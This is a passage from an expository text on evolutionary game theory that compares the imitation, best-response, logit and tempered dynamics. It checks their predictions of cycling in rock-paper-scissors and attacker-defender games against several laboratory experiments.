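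In the second part of the premise about options, Zusai requires that access to better strategies not depend on a player's current strategy. Suppose three jobs pay 0, 0.1 and 1, and workers in the worst job hear only of vacancies in the middle one, while workers in the middle job hear of vacancies in the best. With Q(gap) = gap, a worker in the worst job has an expected net gain of 0.005. Once she moves to the middle job, her gap is 0.9 and her expected net gain is 0.405, so her switch raises the total. A worker who looked ahead would value the middle job for the access it gives, so moving on current pay alone would not make sense even if she expected pay never to change.

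When payoffs push deviations further out, as in the version with a win of 1 and a loss of −2, the payoff effect is positive, and G rises or falls depending on how this effect compares with the other two. That balance differs between reluctant and random players. Laboratory experiments have tested both versions where payoffs push deviations out and versions where they push back.

### Why imitators circle

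Imitators gain by every switch, and in a contractive game their switching reduces the payoff advantage that motivates it, as it does for other agents. But an imitator can choose only among the strategies she happens to see, and those depend on the population state.

In the zero-sum version with 50, 20 and 30 per cent of players on Rock, Paper and Scissors, the payoffs are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. Revisers follow proportional imitation, copying a better-paid player with probability equal to the payoff difference. An imitator's expected net gain is an average over the people she might meet, and G for the whole population is half the variance of payoffs, or 0.02. Rock and Paper both gain players and Scissors loses them. The remaining Scissors players are then more likely to meet someone with a higher payoff, so their expected gain rises even with payoffs unchanged. Zusai calls this refuelling.

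The table shows the effects at this state, which it calls A, and at a state B with 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

| Game and rule | State | G | Payoff effect | Switching effect | Availability effect | Change in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 2, loss −1, tempered | A | 0.119 | −0.116 | −0.084 | 0 | −0.200 |
| Win 1, loss −1, tempered | A | 0.040 | 0 | −0.019 | 0 | −0.019 |
| Win 1, loss −1, replicator | A | 0.020 | 0 | −0.0058 | +0.0028 | −0.0030 |
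| Win 1, loss −1, replicator | B | 0.020 | 0 | −0.0028 | +0.0058 | +0.0030 |

*Net gains in evolutionary dynamics* proves that when a replicator population plays a zero-sum game, the availability effect is positive at every state that is not a rest point. In this game, it exactly offsets the switching effect over a full cycle. The average payoff is zero, so each share's growth rate equals its strategy's payoff. The three payoffs add up to zero, so the product of the three shares stays constant. That product is 0.03 at A and B but 1/27, or about 0.037, at the equilibrium, so the population can never reach the equilibrium. It moves from A to B in about one and a half time units and continues round a closed loop on which each share varies between about 18 and 52 per cent.

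Play stops cycling whenever payoffs push back strictly against deviations, however weakly. In the main example, the product of the three shares rises until they are equal, and play converges under imitation as it does under the other revision rules. Zero-sum games are the boundary case, where payoffs neither counter nor reinforce deviations, so whether play converges depends only on the revision rule.

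As evidence against imitation here, Zusai points to experiments such as Barry O'Neill's of 1987, in which people playing a zero-sum game came close to equilibrium. Average choice frequencies cannot rule out imitation, however, because a population that circles forever also has exactly the equilibrium shares on average. Over one turn of the loop, the logarithm of each share returns to its starting value, so each strategy's average payoff is zero, which is possible only if the three average shares are equal. Only the path over time can distinguish such a population from one that has converged.

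The same calculation explains why imitators might never notice a problem. Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma show that replicator play has finite regret, meaning that the total payoff from any fixed strategy exceeds that of replicator play by at most a bounded amount. In the loop, every fixed strategy earns zero on average, just as the population does.

Giving recent payoffs extra weight can restore convergence. The replicator dynamic is equivalent to scoring each strategy by the sum of its past payoffs and applying the logit formula to the scores to get the strategies' shares. *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) adds a second term to the score, in which the effect of past payoffs fades over time. In the paper's example, this term consists of two fading memories of payoffs, one decaying at rate 1 and the other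 at rate 2. A population that starts near the equilibrium of zero-sum rock-paper-scissors then converges to it.

### Reachable mixed equilibria and collective rationality

Zero-sum games are an important boundary case of contractive games. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that if members of each population meet only members of other populations, a contractive game must have a sum of exactly zero, so it cannot be strictly contractive. When buyers face only sellers, for example, or two firms face each other, there is no crowding within a group to stabilize play.

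So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, ask which mixed equilibria such players can still reach. In their model, each player repeatedly moves part of the way towards a smoothed best response, with logit choice as the standard case. They call an equilibrium uniformly stable if small deviations around it circle without growing or shrinking, however the players weight their possible improvements. If this holds throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, players who start close enough converge to a smoothed equilibrium, provided each step is small. They can get as close to the Nash equilibrium as they like by raising the precision and shortening the steps. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

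Their main theorem is that such an equilibrium is also collectively rational, in the sense that no nearby joint change makes every player better off when we ignore the part of each player's payoff that she cannot influence.

In a game with two players and two strategies each, let z₁ and z₂ be the changes in the players' probabilities of using their first strategy, starting from the mixed equilibrium. Player 1 gains a·z₁z₂ compared with keeping her old mixture, and player 2 likewise gains b·z₁z₂, where a and b are constants of the game. If a and b have opposite signs, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and the players circle. If they have the same sign, some joint change benefits both players and leads them away from the equilibrium.

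In the two-population Hawk-Dove game of the Santa Cruz and Düsseldorf experiments, a and b are both −9. When one side moves to all Hawks and the other to all Doves, each gains 2 by this measure, and the populations did move apart in the laboratory. The Doves ended up earning 3, which is more than the 1 they would have earned by mixing as before against a population of Hawks, but less than the 5 everyone earns at the mixed equilibrium. A move can therefore be collectively rational in So and Ma's sense and still leave one side worse off than it was at the mixed equilibrium.

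The theorem also does not extend to players who meet members of their own population. The Hawk-Dove game in a single population is strictly contractive, yet the population settles at a state where everybody earns less than in a population of Doves. For players who meet only members of other populations, uniform stability throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium is sufficient for convergence, but So and Ma can prove only that uniform stability at the equilibrium itself is necessary. Where the equilibrium is not uniformly stable, they show that some smoothed rule never settles there at high precision, and they conjecture that the same is true of almost all such rules.

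## Cycles in rock-paper-scissors games

In rock-paper-scissors games where payoffs push the population away from the only equilibrium, players' choices cycle. When most players choose Rock, Paper earns the most, so players switch to Paper, then to Scissors, and then back to Rock. Best response, logit choice and the replicator dynamic predict the same direction of rotation but different cycle sizes, which experimenters can measure.

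### Three games with the same equilibrium

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) designed a stable game, S, and an unstable one, Ua. The table gives a player's payoff in points for each pairing of her choice with another player's.

| Own choice | S: meets Rock | S: meets Paper | S: meets Scissors | Ua: meets Rock | Ua: meets Paper | Ua: meets Scissors |
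|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 36 | 24 | 66 | 60 | 0 | 66 |
| Paper | 96 | 36 | 30 | 72 | 60 | 30 |
| Scissors | 24 | 96 | 36 | 0 | 72 | 60 |

In both games, the only Nash equilibrium is for a quarter of the population to play Rock, a quarter Paper and half Scissors, which gives every strategy a payoff of 48. A third game, Ub, is Ua with the roles of Rock and Paper exchanged. It has the same equilibrium, but Rock beats Paper, so the cycle should run the other way.

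The equilibrium is stable if the product of the three wins exceeds the product of the three losses, with each measured relative to the payoff of a tie. In Ua a tie pays 60, the wins are 6, 12 and 12 above that, and the losses are 60, 30 and 60 below it. The products are 864 and 108,000, so the equilibrium is unstable. In S a tie pays 36 and the two products are swapped, so the equilibrium is stable. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, proved that this comparison determines stability under the best response dynamic.

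### The Shapley triangle

Why should the value of a tie matter so much? Under best response, users of the currently best strategy meet one another more and more often, so its payoff moves towards the payoff of a tie. If u is the best available payoff, this gives

du/dt = tie payoff − u

In both games u is 48 at the equilibrium and higher everywhere else. In S, u falls towards the tie payoff of 36 until it reaches 48, so the population ends up at the equilibrium. A population that starts with everybody on Rock has u = 96 and reaches the equilibrium after ln 5, or about 1.6, units of time, cycling faster and faster on the way. In Ua, u rises towards the tie payoff of 60, so after the slightest disturbance the population leaves the equilibrium and spirals outwards until u is 60.

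It does not go all the way to the edge. The states at which u equals 60 include a triangle, and the population ends up travelling round it. Lloyd Shapley found the first cycle of this kind in 1964, in a game between two players, and Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer named such cycles Shapley polygons. The triangle of Ua has these sides:

| Best strategy on this side | Shares at the start (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Shares at the end | Time taken |
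|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.018, 0.089, 0.893 | 0.694, 0.028, 0.278 | 1.17 |
| Paper | 0.694, 0.028, 0.278 | 0.156, 0.781, 0.063 | 1.49 |
| Scissors | 0.156, 0.781, 0.063 | 0.018, 0.089, 0.893 | 2.17 |

A full cycle takes 4.83 units of time. Each strategy's share ends the cycle where it began, so its average over the cycle equals the fraction of time that strategy was the best response. For Rock that is 1.17/4.83, or 0.24. The time average around the triangle is about (0.24, 0.31, 0.45), and in Ub it is about (0.31, 0.24, 0.45). In *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) proposed this average as a prediction about play in games with an unstable equilibrium and called it the TASP, for "time average of the Shapley polygon".

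Whether people's average choices approach it depends on how they weigh past play. In fictitious play, each player best responds to what opponents have done so far. If she weighs all past play equally, her beliefs move more slowly as experience accumulates. In Ua, each cycle then takes 125 times as long as the one before, so the average never settles. If she gives recent play more weight, as most laboratory estimates suggest, the cycle keeps a constant speed and the average converges.

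In Ua the average of the triangle is only about 0.08 from the equilibrium, so averages alone can make cycling look like equilibrium play, as they can with imitators in the zero-sum game. Benaïm and colleagues think this had already happened in price-setting experiments, where sellers' prices matched a mixed equilibrium on average while moving in clear cycles.

The population also earns slightly more on the triangle, averaging about 51.1 points against 48 at the equilibrium, because it is often concentrated on one strategy and ties are nearly as good as wins. A player who could always switch instantly to the best strategy would earn 60.

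### Imitators spiral to the edge

Replicator play in Ua also spirals outwards, but it continues to the boundary. Near the equilibrium, each turn multiplies its distance from that point by about eleven.

Further out, near the Rock corner, one player in a thousand might use Paper, one in a thousand Scissors, and the rest Rock. Paper's share then grows at a rate of 12 and Scissors' share shrinks at a rate of 60, so in the time Paper needs to grow a thousandfold, Scissors shrinks by a factor of 1000⁵. Once Paper has taken over, Scissors can beat it but has to grow back from almost nothing, while Rock disappears in the same way. Losses are five times as large as the corresponding wins at all three corners, so the stays near the corners lengthen by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 per round, which is the ratio of the two products in the stability test. In S the factor is 1/125 and the population moves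 away from the corners.

The two dynamics are more similar than this suggests. The factor of 125 also appeared for fictitious players who weight all past play equally, and Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer show that the time average of replicator play follows the same triangle that best response play follows directly. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) extends the connection to games with any number of players. It proves that a repeating sequence of pure strategies is stable under best response exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, and gives a test for this that a computer can run quickly. An experimenter can therefore tell which of the two rules people use from the size of the swings, but not from the order in which strategies take the lead.

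### Logit choice and the birth of a cycle

Logit players in Ua may not cycle at all if their precision λ is low. People revise regardless of payoffs, which shrinks a small deviation from the logit equilibrium at a rate of 1. But the deviation also changes payoffs, and the choices that respond to those payoffs enlarge it at a rate of about 5.6λ near this equilibrium. The deviation therefore grows when λ exceeds about 0.18 per point. At that precision the logit equilibrium is roughly (0.21, 0.29, 0.50). In S the payoff changes shrink the deviation, so the logit equilibrium is stable at every precision.

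A precision of 0.18 is not especially low, since a player with that precision picks the better of two strategies 86 per cent of the time when their payoffs differ by ten points. People who choose with this precision should settle at a steady state in a game that is classified as unstable in theory.

Just above the threshold, a small cycle appears around the equilibrium and attracts play from nearby, a change called a Hopf bifurcation. The cycle grows from zero size as precision rises, and in the calculations of Cason and colleagues it approaches the Shapley triangle when precision is very high. Hommes and Ochea (2012), in *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics*, show that such stable cycles can arise with only three strategies under logit choice, but not under the replicator dynamic. Replicator play follows closed loops in the zero-sum game, but these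 all turn into spirals if the product of wins differs even slightly from the product of losses.

A cycle of moderate size is not enough to identify noisy best response, because a little randomness can also produce one among imitators. Mobilia (2009), in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, adds mutation to the replicator dynamic, so that some individuals change strategy at random. With a high mutation rate the population settles at a mixed state, and with a low one it can settle into a limit cycle that arises through a Hopf bifurcation.

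### Eight players and a heat map

Cason and colleagues ran eleven sessions with groups of eight students at Purdue University and the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each player saw a triangle on screen whose corners were the three strategies, under neutral labels, and clicked on the corner or mixture she wanted. A heat map showed what every possible mixture would earn against the group's current average, so players could find a best response by its colour instead of calculating it.

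A session consisted of five blocks of five 180-second periods, and the game changed from block to block. The experimenters also varied how players could adjust:

- *Continuous slow.* The player's mixture moved gradually towards the point she had clicked, and needed ten seconds to travel from one corner to another.
- *Continuous instant.* The mixture jumped to the new point at once.
- *Discrete mixed.* The period consisted of twenty rounds of nine seconds, and everybody chose a mixture for the next round.
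- *Discrete pure.* The same, but players could choose only a corner.

Groups played S and Ua under all four conditions and Ub only under the slow one, with six sessions for each of the nine combinations.

To measure rotation, the experimenters drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted how often the group's mixture crossed it in each direction. The rotation index is counter-clockwise crossings minus clockwise crossings, divided by total crossings. To measure the size of the swings, they averaged the squared distance between the mixture and the equilibrium, excluding the first period of each block.

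| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff | Squared distance | Rotation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nash equilibrium* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 48 | 0 | |
| *Triangle of Ua* | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 51.1 | 0.187 | 1 |
| *Triangle of Ub* | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 51.1 | 0.187 | −1 |
| S, slow | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.500 | 48.03 | 0.014 | 0.86 |
| S, instant | 0.226 | 0.269 | 0.504 | 47.59 | 0.039 | 0.64 |
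| S, discrete mixed | 0.242 | 0.294 | 0.464 | 47.95 | 0.048 | 0.30 |
| S, discrete pure | 0.247 | 0.320 | 0.433 | 47.57 | 0.093 | −0.04 |
| Ua, slow | 0.228 | 0.281 | 0.491 | 49.08 | 0.044 | 1.00 |
| Ua, instant | 0.247 | 0.318 | 0.435 | 49.82 | 0.112 | 0.89 |
| Ua, discrete mixed | 0.225 | 0.342 | 0.433 | 49.70 | 0.089 | 0.78 |
| Ua, discrete pure | 0.205 | 0.337 | 0.458 | 50.71 | 0.129 | 0.68 |
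| Ub, slow | 0.303 | 0.240 | 0.457 | 48.81 | 0.048 | −0.94 |

The theory's clearest success is in predicting the direction of rotation. Ua groups rotated counter-clockwise and Ub groups clockwise, as predicted. Under slow adjustment, the Ua groups crossed the line counter-clockwise about eight times per period and almost never clockwise. Only the two discrete treatments of S showed no significant rotation.

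The swings were significantly larger in Ua than in S under every way of adjusting, but always significantly smaller than on the Shapley triangle. The experimenters report a value of 0.187 for the triangle. Their 2012 draft has 0.181, and integrating along the three sides gives 0.182, but the comparison holds with any of these values. The discrepancy is much larger for the replicator dynamic, under which the population spends nearly all its time close to the corners and so has a squared distance of at least 0.375.

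In most treatments of the unstable games, average play was closer to the average of the triangle than to the equilibrium. Statistical tests reject the equilibrium in all five cases and the triangle's average in two. But noise alone could explain part of this evidence, whether or not play cycles. In Ua people used Paper more than Rock, as the triangle predicts, and they did the same in all four treatments of S, which has no triangle. The logit equilibrium of S also puts more weight on Paper than on Rock. At a precision of 0.18 it is about (0.24, 0.29, 0.47), very close to average play in the discrete mixed groups. In Ua under slow adjustment, average play was also closer to the logit equilibrium at that precision than to the triangle's average.

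Payoffs in the unstable games were significantly above 48 in every treatment, but they add little to the measurements of distance. If the group's mixture scatters evenly around the equilibrium with a squared distance of d, the average payoff in Ua rises by about 20d, because scatter produces more ties. In S it falls by the same amount. For Ua, this predicts a gain of 0.9 points under slow adjustment, compared with 1.1 observed, and 2.6 points in the discrete pure treatment, compared with 2.7 observed. Any movement away from the equilibrium would have raised payoffs in the unstable games, even without rotation.

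### Cycles that should have died out

The cycles in S were unexpected. Groups under slow adjustment completed about nine cycles in three minutes. Even in the last periods of a block, the squared distance from equilibrium stayed near 0.01, so the mixture was typically about 0.1 away. Individual cycles in one sample period reached 0.2.

These swings cannot be the remains of an initial disturbance. Near the equilibrium of S, deviations should shrink by a factor of at least eleven with each cycle, for both replicator and logit players. A deviation of 0.2 should therefore be smaller than 0.002 after two cycles, and seven more cycles followed. The swings did shrink from the first period to the last in all twelve continuous blocks of S, but towards a positive size, not zero.

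Cason and colleagues suspect that too many players reacted at once, an explanation they proposed after seeing the data. If several people respond to the same state before seeing each other's moves, the group overshoots, and a stable game can keep cycling. Chance could also explain the cycles. A group of eight deviates randomly from its average behavior, and in a game whose payoffs rotate, each random deviation sets off part of a turn in the same direction before it fades. The cycles in S were irregular, with many small turns and a few large ones, as one would expect if chance kept them going. Overshooting and chance may both have contributed, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

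The frequency of the cycles did fit the theory. In all three games, the payoffs make small deviations from equilibrium rotate at the same speed, so precise logit players should cycle equally often in each. Cason and colleagues found no significant difference in frequency between S and the unstable games.

### Experiments without visible cycles

Cason and colleagues had found no cycles in their earlier game with Dumb. There were also none in an early version of an experiment by Hoffman, Suetens, Gneezy and Nowak, which they summarize. A loss cost 1, a tie paid nothing and a win paid 0.1, 1 or 3, depending on the session. Thirty groups played 100 rounds, and the computer matched each player's choice against the choices of everyone else in the group. Only the version with a win of 3 has an evolutionarily stable equilibrium. In all three versions, players chose each strategy about a third of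 the time on average. In a typical round, a group's distance from that mixture was about what independent random choice would produce, except that it was larger when a win paid 0.1.

In a small group, random choice can hide a cycle. If eight people each pick a pure strategy independently with the equilibrium probabilities of S, the expected squared distance is 0.078. The squared distance was 0.093 for the discrete pure groups in S, so most of their movement could be chance. Under slow adjustment, each player's mixture changes gradually, which removes most of this noise and makes a much smaller cycle visible.

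Longer records can also bring a weak cycle to light. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had 360 students in Zhejiang play 300 rounds in sixty groups of six. The computer paired the players at random in each round, and each learned only her own result and her opponent's choice. A loss paid 0, a tie 1 and a win a, which took one of five values. The equilibrium is unstable when a is below 2 and stable when it is above. After excluding one group whose players hardly ever changed their action, the experimenters counted the net number of turns per round:

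| Payoff of a win | Observed turns per round | Predicted from responses to the last result | Predicted if only one's own last choice matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.026 | −0.001 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.030 | −0.002 |
| 9 | 0.022 | 0.018 | −0.008 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.017 | −0.008 |

This is one turn every 32 to 56 rounds, in the direction from Rock to Paper to Scissors. The rotation is significant at every payoff, including 100, where the equilibrium is deeply stable, and it was slightly faster in the second half of the sessions than in the first. At this speed, the twenty-round periods in the discrete treatments of Cason and colleagues would contain little more than half a turn. Three of those four treatments showed a net rotation at least that large. The exception, S with pure strategies, had the smallest rotation index of all.

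Cycles can also go unseen when an experimenter reports only average frequencies. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* (Engle-Warnick and Hopkins, 2006), fixed pairs of players had average frequencies close to equilibrium in every treatment, but the same data contained strong cycles.

### Responding to the last opponent

The prediction in the third column of the table comes from a simple model in which a player repeats her choice or switches to one of the other two with probabilities that depend on whether she just won, tied or lost. Wang and colleagues took these probabilities from the data. Winners mostly repeated their choice. When a was at least 2, losers most often moved from Rock to Scissors, from Scissors to Paper, or from Paper to Rock.

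With these probabilities, a group can rotate even if nobody prefers a direction. Suppose that players stay with probability 0.6 after a win, 0.4 after a tie and 0.2 after a loss, and that those who leave pick either alternative with equal probability. If 40 per cent start on Rock and 30 per cent on each of the others, Paper players win more often than Scissors players, so more of them stay. After one round, Rock has 34.0 per cent, Paper 33.9 and Scissors 32.1, and the population has begun to shift towards Paper.

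The habits that Wang and colleagues found look a good deal like best response with very little information, although they contrast their model with logit choice, in which players know the state of the whole population. A player who loses with Rock has met Paper, which Scissors would have beaten. A player who wins with Rock has met Scissors, which Rock would beat again. In Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, people who had drawn with Rock tended to move to Paper, which would have beaten the opponent's Rock, and losers moved from Rock to Scissors, as in Zhejiang. All of these responses are best replies to the opponent's last choice, so they resemble the sampling best response of Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux with a sample of one. Dyson and colleagues call the pattern irrational because their computer opponent chose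 at random, so its last choice held no information about the next.

*Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (a 2025 study of individual players) cites work in which people's tendency to stay after a win changed with the size of the reward, while their tendency to switch after a loss did not. This fits a noisy best reply less easily, because under logit choice both tendencies should respond to payoffs. Players in Zhejiang were also more likely to repeat their last choice than to move in either direction, most of all when a win paid barely more than a tie. One would expect this if people are reluctant to move for small gains, but logit choice does not include such reluctance. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), a review, describes the conditional-response model as a summary of behaviour that may result from some learning process.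 The model does not yet explain where its probabilities come from.

### How far the data separate the rules

Exact best response and the pure replicator dynamic both predict larger swings than anyone has observed in these games. Noisy best response predicts smaller swings, and in Ua a precision somewhat above 0.18 would account for the direction, persistence and rough size of the cycles. Cason and colleagues prefer this interpretation.

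There is some room for doubt about this. Squared distances in Ua range from 0.044 to 0.129 across treatments with identical payoffs. A single precision gives a single cycle, so either the method of adjustment changed how precisely people chose, or something besides precision also matters. The precisions that Cason and colleagues estimated in the game with Dumb, at most 0.07 per point, would not produce a cycle in Ua. Perhaps the heat map made people much more precise, in which case the result may not carry over to people without one.

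Imitation with some noise also remains a possible explanation. Mobilia's model with mutations produces moderate cycles, but noisy imitation can also bring a population close to the edges. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game*, simulated groups of 10 to 100 imitators with a small rate of random change. The groups gathered near the centre when the equilibrium was stable. When it was unstable, they spent most of their time near the middle of an edge, with one strategy almost absent. The laboratory groups did not usually get that close to an edge.

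More detailed measurements of rotation have not helped to tell the rules apart. In *Dynamic Structure in a Four-strategy Game*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues had groups of six play a four-strategy game for 1,000 rounds and measured the rotation for each pair of strategies. Raising one payoff from 1/4 to 4 reversed the rotation between the first and third strategies, from 0.0021 to −0.0024, as both the replicator dynamic and logit choice predict.

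Varying what players know is probably the best way to separate noisy best response from noisy imitation. In the heat-map experiment, players saw the payoff of every option and had no need to copy anyone, while in the Zhejiang experiment they saw one opponent's choice and its result. An experiment that kept the game and the way of adjusting choices the same, but gave some groups only the payoffs of strategies and others only their neighbours' results, would show whether the size of the cycle depends on the switching rule or on something all the rules share.

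## Reluctance to switch and random choice have different effects on cycles

In the unstable rock-paper-scissors game, logit players settle down if their precision is below about 0.18 per point. A very reluctant population generally doesn't, even though reluctant players also respond weakly to small payoff gaps. The reason is easy to see in a game with only two strategies on each side, and an experiment with that game gives some evidence about which kind of weak response people have.

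### Attackers and defenders

In the game that Stephenson (2018), in *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics*, designed, a population of attackers and a population of defenders choose between the same two targets. Attackers want to hit the target with fewer defenders, and defenders want to guard the target with more attackers. Everyone also gains from choosing the same target as others on their own side. The payoffs for target 1 are

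attacker: M × (share of defenders on target 2) + C × (share of attackers on target 1)
defender: M × (share of attackers on target 1) + C × (share of defenders on target 1)

and those for target 2 have the same form. M is the strength of the conflict and C the strength of the coordination motive. As long as M exceeds C, the only Nash equilibrium is an even split on both sides.

The even split is also the logit equilibrium at every precision, because payoffs are equal there and random choice also divides people evenly. Changing C therefore changes neither prediction, but it does affect what happens after a disturbance. When attackers gather on target 1, defenders follow them, and the attackers then leave for target 2, where the defenders follow again. The coordination motive makes each side slower to leave a target where it has gathered, which widens the cycle.

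### When logit players settle

Write a for the attackers' share on target 1 minus one half, and d for the same quantity among defenders. Target 1's payoff advantage is 2Ca − 2Md for attackers and 2Ma + 2Cd for defenders. For small advantages, the logit probability of choosing target 1 is one half plus λ/4 times the advantage. Near the even split, the logit dynamic is therefore approximately

da/dt = (λC/2 − 1)a − (λM/2)d
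dd/dt = (λM/2)a + (λC/2 − 1)d

The eigenvalues of this system are λC/2 − 1 ± iλM/2. The real part is the rate at which the distance from equilibrium grows, so play settles if λC is below 2 and cycles if it is above 2. The imaginary part is the speed of rotation, and the strength of the conflict affects only this speed.

Stephenson proves that with enough noise, play converges to the equilibrium from any starting point, and that the noise required rises with C. The proof uses a cautious bound, a noise level 1/λ above M + C. Linearising Stephenson's equations as above gives the exact local threshold, a noise level of C/2.

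As in rock-paper-scissors, the term −1 comes from people who revise regardless of payoffs. Their revisions pull the population towards the middle, against the coordination motive.

Cianfanelli and Como (2023) prove in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games* that every population game has a noise level above which a single logit equilibrium attracts every starting point. Their example is a rock-paper-scissors game with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 2 for a tie. At a precision (inverse noise) of 1, play settles at the even mixture. At 2 it cycles, and at 5 everybody ends up on one strategy. The linearisation used above gives a precision of 1.5 as the boundary between settling and cycling.

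The logit equilibrium that random choice stabilises is usually not a Nash equilibrium. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) finds the same trade-off among replicator rules that use filtered records of past payoffs. No rule in a broad class of these can stabilise certain isolated Nash equilibria. Adding random exploration can stabilise a logit equilibrium in any game with smooth payoffs, but that equilibrium is generally not Nash. In the attacker-defender game the two equilibria coincide, so random choice stabilises the Nash equilibrium itself.

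### Why reluctance alone does not calm play

Now let the players follow the tempered rule with Q(gap) = q × gap, where a small q means great reluctance. Near the even split, about half of each side is on the worse target, and the equations become

da/dt = q(Ca − Md)
dd/dt = q(Ma + Cd)

with eigenvalues qC ± iqM. The term −1 has gone, because tempered players stay where they are when payoffs are equal. Any positive C makes the distance grow, however small q is. Halving q halves both the growth and the rotation, so the population follows the same spiral at half the speed. With M = 2.60 and C = 2.40, a small deviation would grow about 330-fold in one turn, and with M = 4.80 and C = 0.20 by about 30 per cent.

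Zusai's total net gain, G, extends this result to games with more strategies. Zusai uses G to prove convergence, and the argument below uses it in the opposite direction. Steps 2 to 4 are a new derivation, not a theorem of Zusai's. Take a Nash equilibrium at which people use every strategy, and suppose that payoffs strictly reinforce every small deviation from it. Let r be the population's distance from this equilibrium.

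1. For tempered players, G changes through the payoff effect and the switching effect.
2. Payoff gaps near the equilibrium are proportional to r. Since Q rises from zero with a positive slope, the speed of the population is proportional to r too. The payoff effect multiplies this speed by the speed at which payoffs change, so it is of order r², and it is positive.
3. A player who switches gives up an expected net gain of order r², and she switches with a probability of order r. The switching effect is therefore negative but only of order r³.
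4. Close enough to the equilibrium, the payoff effect is larger and G rises. Since G is zero at the equilibrium and positive at every other nearby state, the population moves away.

The result does not depend on the positive slope. If Q(gap) is proportional to the square of the gap, the two effects are of order r⁴ and r⁵, and the population still leaves, but more slowly.

The attacker-defender game confirms the orders of the effects. In the table, Q(gap) = gap/5, defenders are evenly split, and the split among attackers is off balance by the distance shown. Effects are in thousandths.

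| Game | Distance | Payoff effect | Switching effect | Change in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 2.60, C = 2.40 | 0.1 | +20.1 | −2.3 | +17.8 |
| M = 2.60, C = 2.40 | 0.01 | +0.236 | −0.0025 | +0.234 |
| M = 4.80, C = 0.20 | 0.1 | +3.7 | −8.8 | −5.2 |
| M = 4.80, C = 0.20 | 0.01 | +0.037 | −0.009 | +0.028 |

When the distance shrinks tenfold, the payoff effect falls roughly a hundredfold and the switching effect roughly a thousandfold. The third row also shows that play can stay close to an unstable equilibrium. With weak coordination, G already falls at a distance of 0.1, so play leaves the equilibrium but remains on a cycle with a radius of about 0.05.

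A minimum switching cost changes the conclusion. If nobody in the strong-coordination game switches for a gain of less than 50 cents, deviations smaller than 0.07 do not change, but larger ones can still grow. Slow growth can also look like stability in a short experiment, because very reluctant players may not drift noticeably far before the session ends.

For two strategies, one condition covers both kinds of weak response. Let ρ₀ be the probability that a player switches when both strategies pay the same, and let s be the rate at which this probability rises with the gain from switching. If the switching probability is smooth at zero, the same linearisation shows that the even split is stable when C is below ρ₀/s. Logit choice has ρ₀ = 1/2 and s = λ/4, so the threshold is λC = 2. Tempered players have ρ₀ = 0, so no positive C meets the condition. Random choice calms the cycle because players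 sometimes switch for no gain, which reluctant players never do.

### Three treatments with one equilibrium

Stephenson tested the game with 120 people in six sessions, two for each of three versions. M + C was always $5, so every player would earn $2.50 a minute at the equilibrium of each version. Each session had ten attackers and ten defenders, who kept their roles for eight forty-second periods. Players moved a bar on the screen to choose any mixture of the two targets. They saw what each target was currently paying, but not what the others chose or earned.

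The table compares the average distance from equilibrium with the rules' long-run predictions. The logit column is Stephenson's and uses the precision that best fits the players' switches. The tempered column is an illustrative calculation with Q proportional to the gap, and its values hold for any degree of reluctance. The rotation index is the one Cason and colleagues used, and it equals 1 when all turns are in the same direction.

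| Coordination | M | C | Logit | Tempered | Observed | Rotation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.84 |
| Weak | $4.80 | $0.20 | 0 | about 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.86 |
| Strong | $2.60 | $2.40 | 0.411 | at least 0.5 | 0.226 | 0.94 |

Play stayed near the equilibrium with no coordination and with weak coordination, and its distance from the equilibrium did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.54). With strong coordination, play was about three times as far away. Theories based only on equilibria predict no difference between the versions. Evolutionary stability does predict a difference, but it wrongly groups the weak version with the strong one because it classifies the equilibrium as unstable whenever C is positive.

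Stephenson takes this pattern as support for explicit dynamics, but it is weaker evidence for one dynamic over another. The cycle that reluctant players should produce under weak coordination is smaller than the movement Stephenson observed with no coordination, so the experiment could hardly have detected such a cycle.

The strong version separates the rules better. Tempered players should end up cycling along the edge of the square of possible states, with nearly everyone in one population choosing the same target at any moment. *Adaptive Behavior in Continuous Time* (Stephenson, 2017), an earlier account with only the zero and strong versions, reports that the observed cycles were smooth and stayed away from the edge, even in the second half of each period. The average share on each target was within one percentage point of one half, so here too the averages alone would have looked like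 equilibrium play.

Logit choice correctly predicts an interior cycle, but the predicted cycle is almost twice as large as the observed one. A precision just under 1, only slightly above the threshold of 0.83 for this version, would produce a cycle of about the observed size. The estimated precision is 1.67, so the players may have been noisier than this single estimate implies, at least in some sessions.

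### Switching to the worse target

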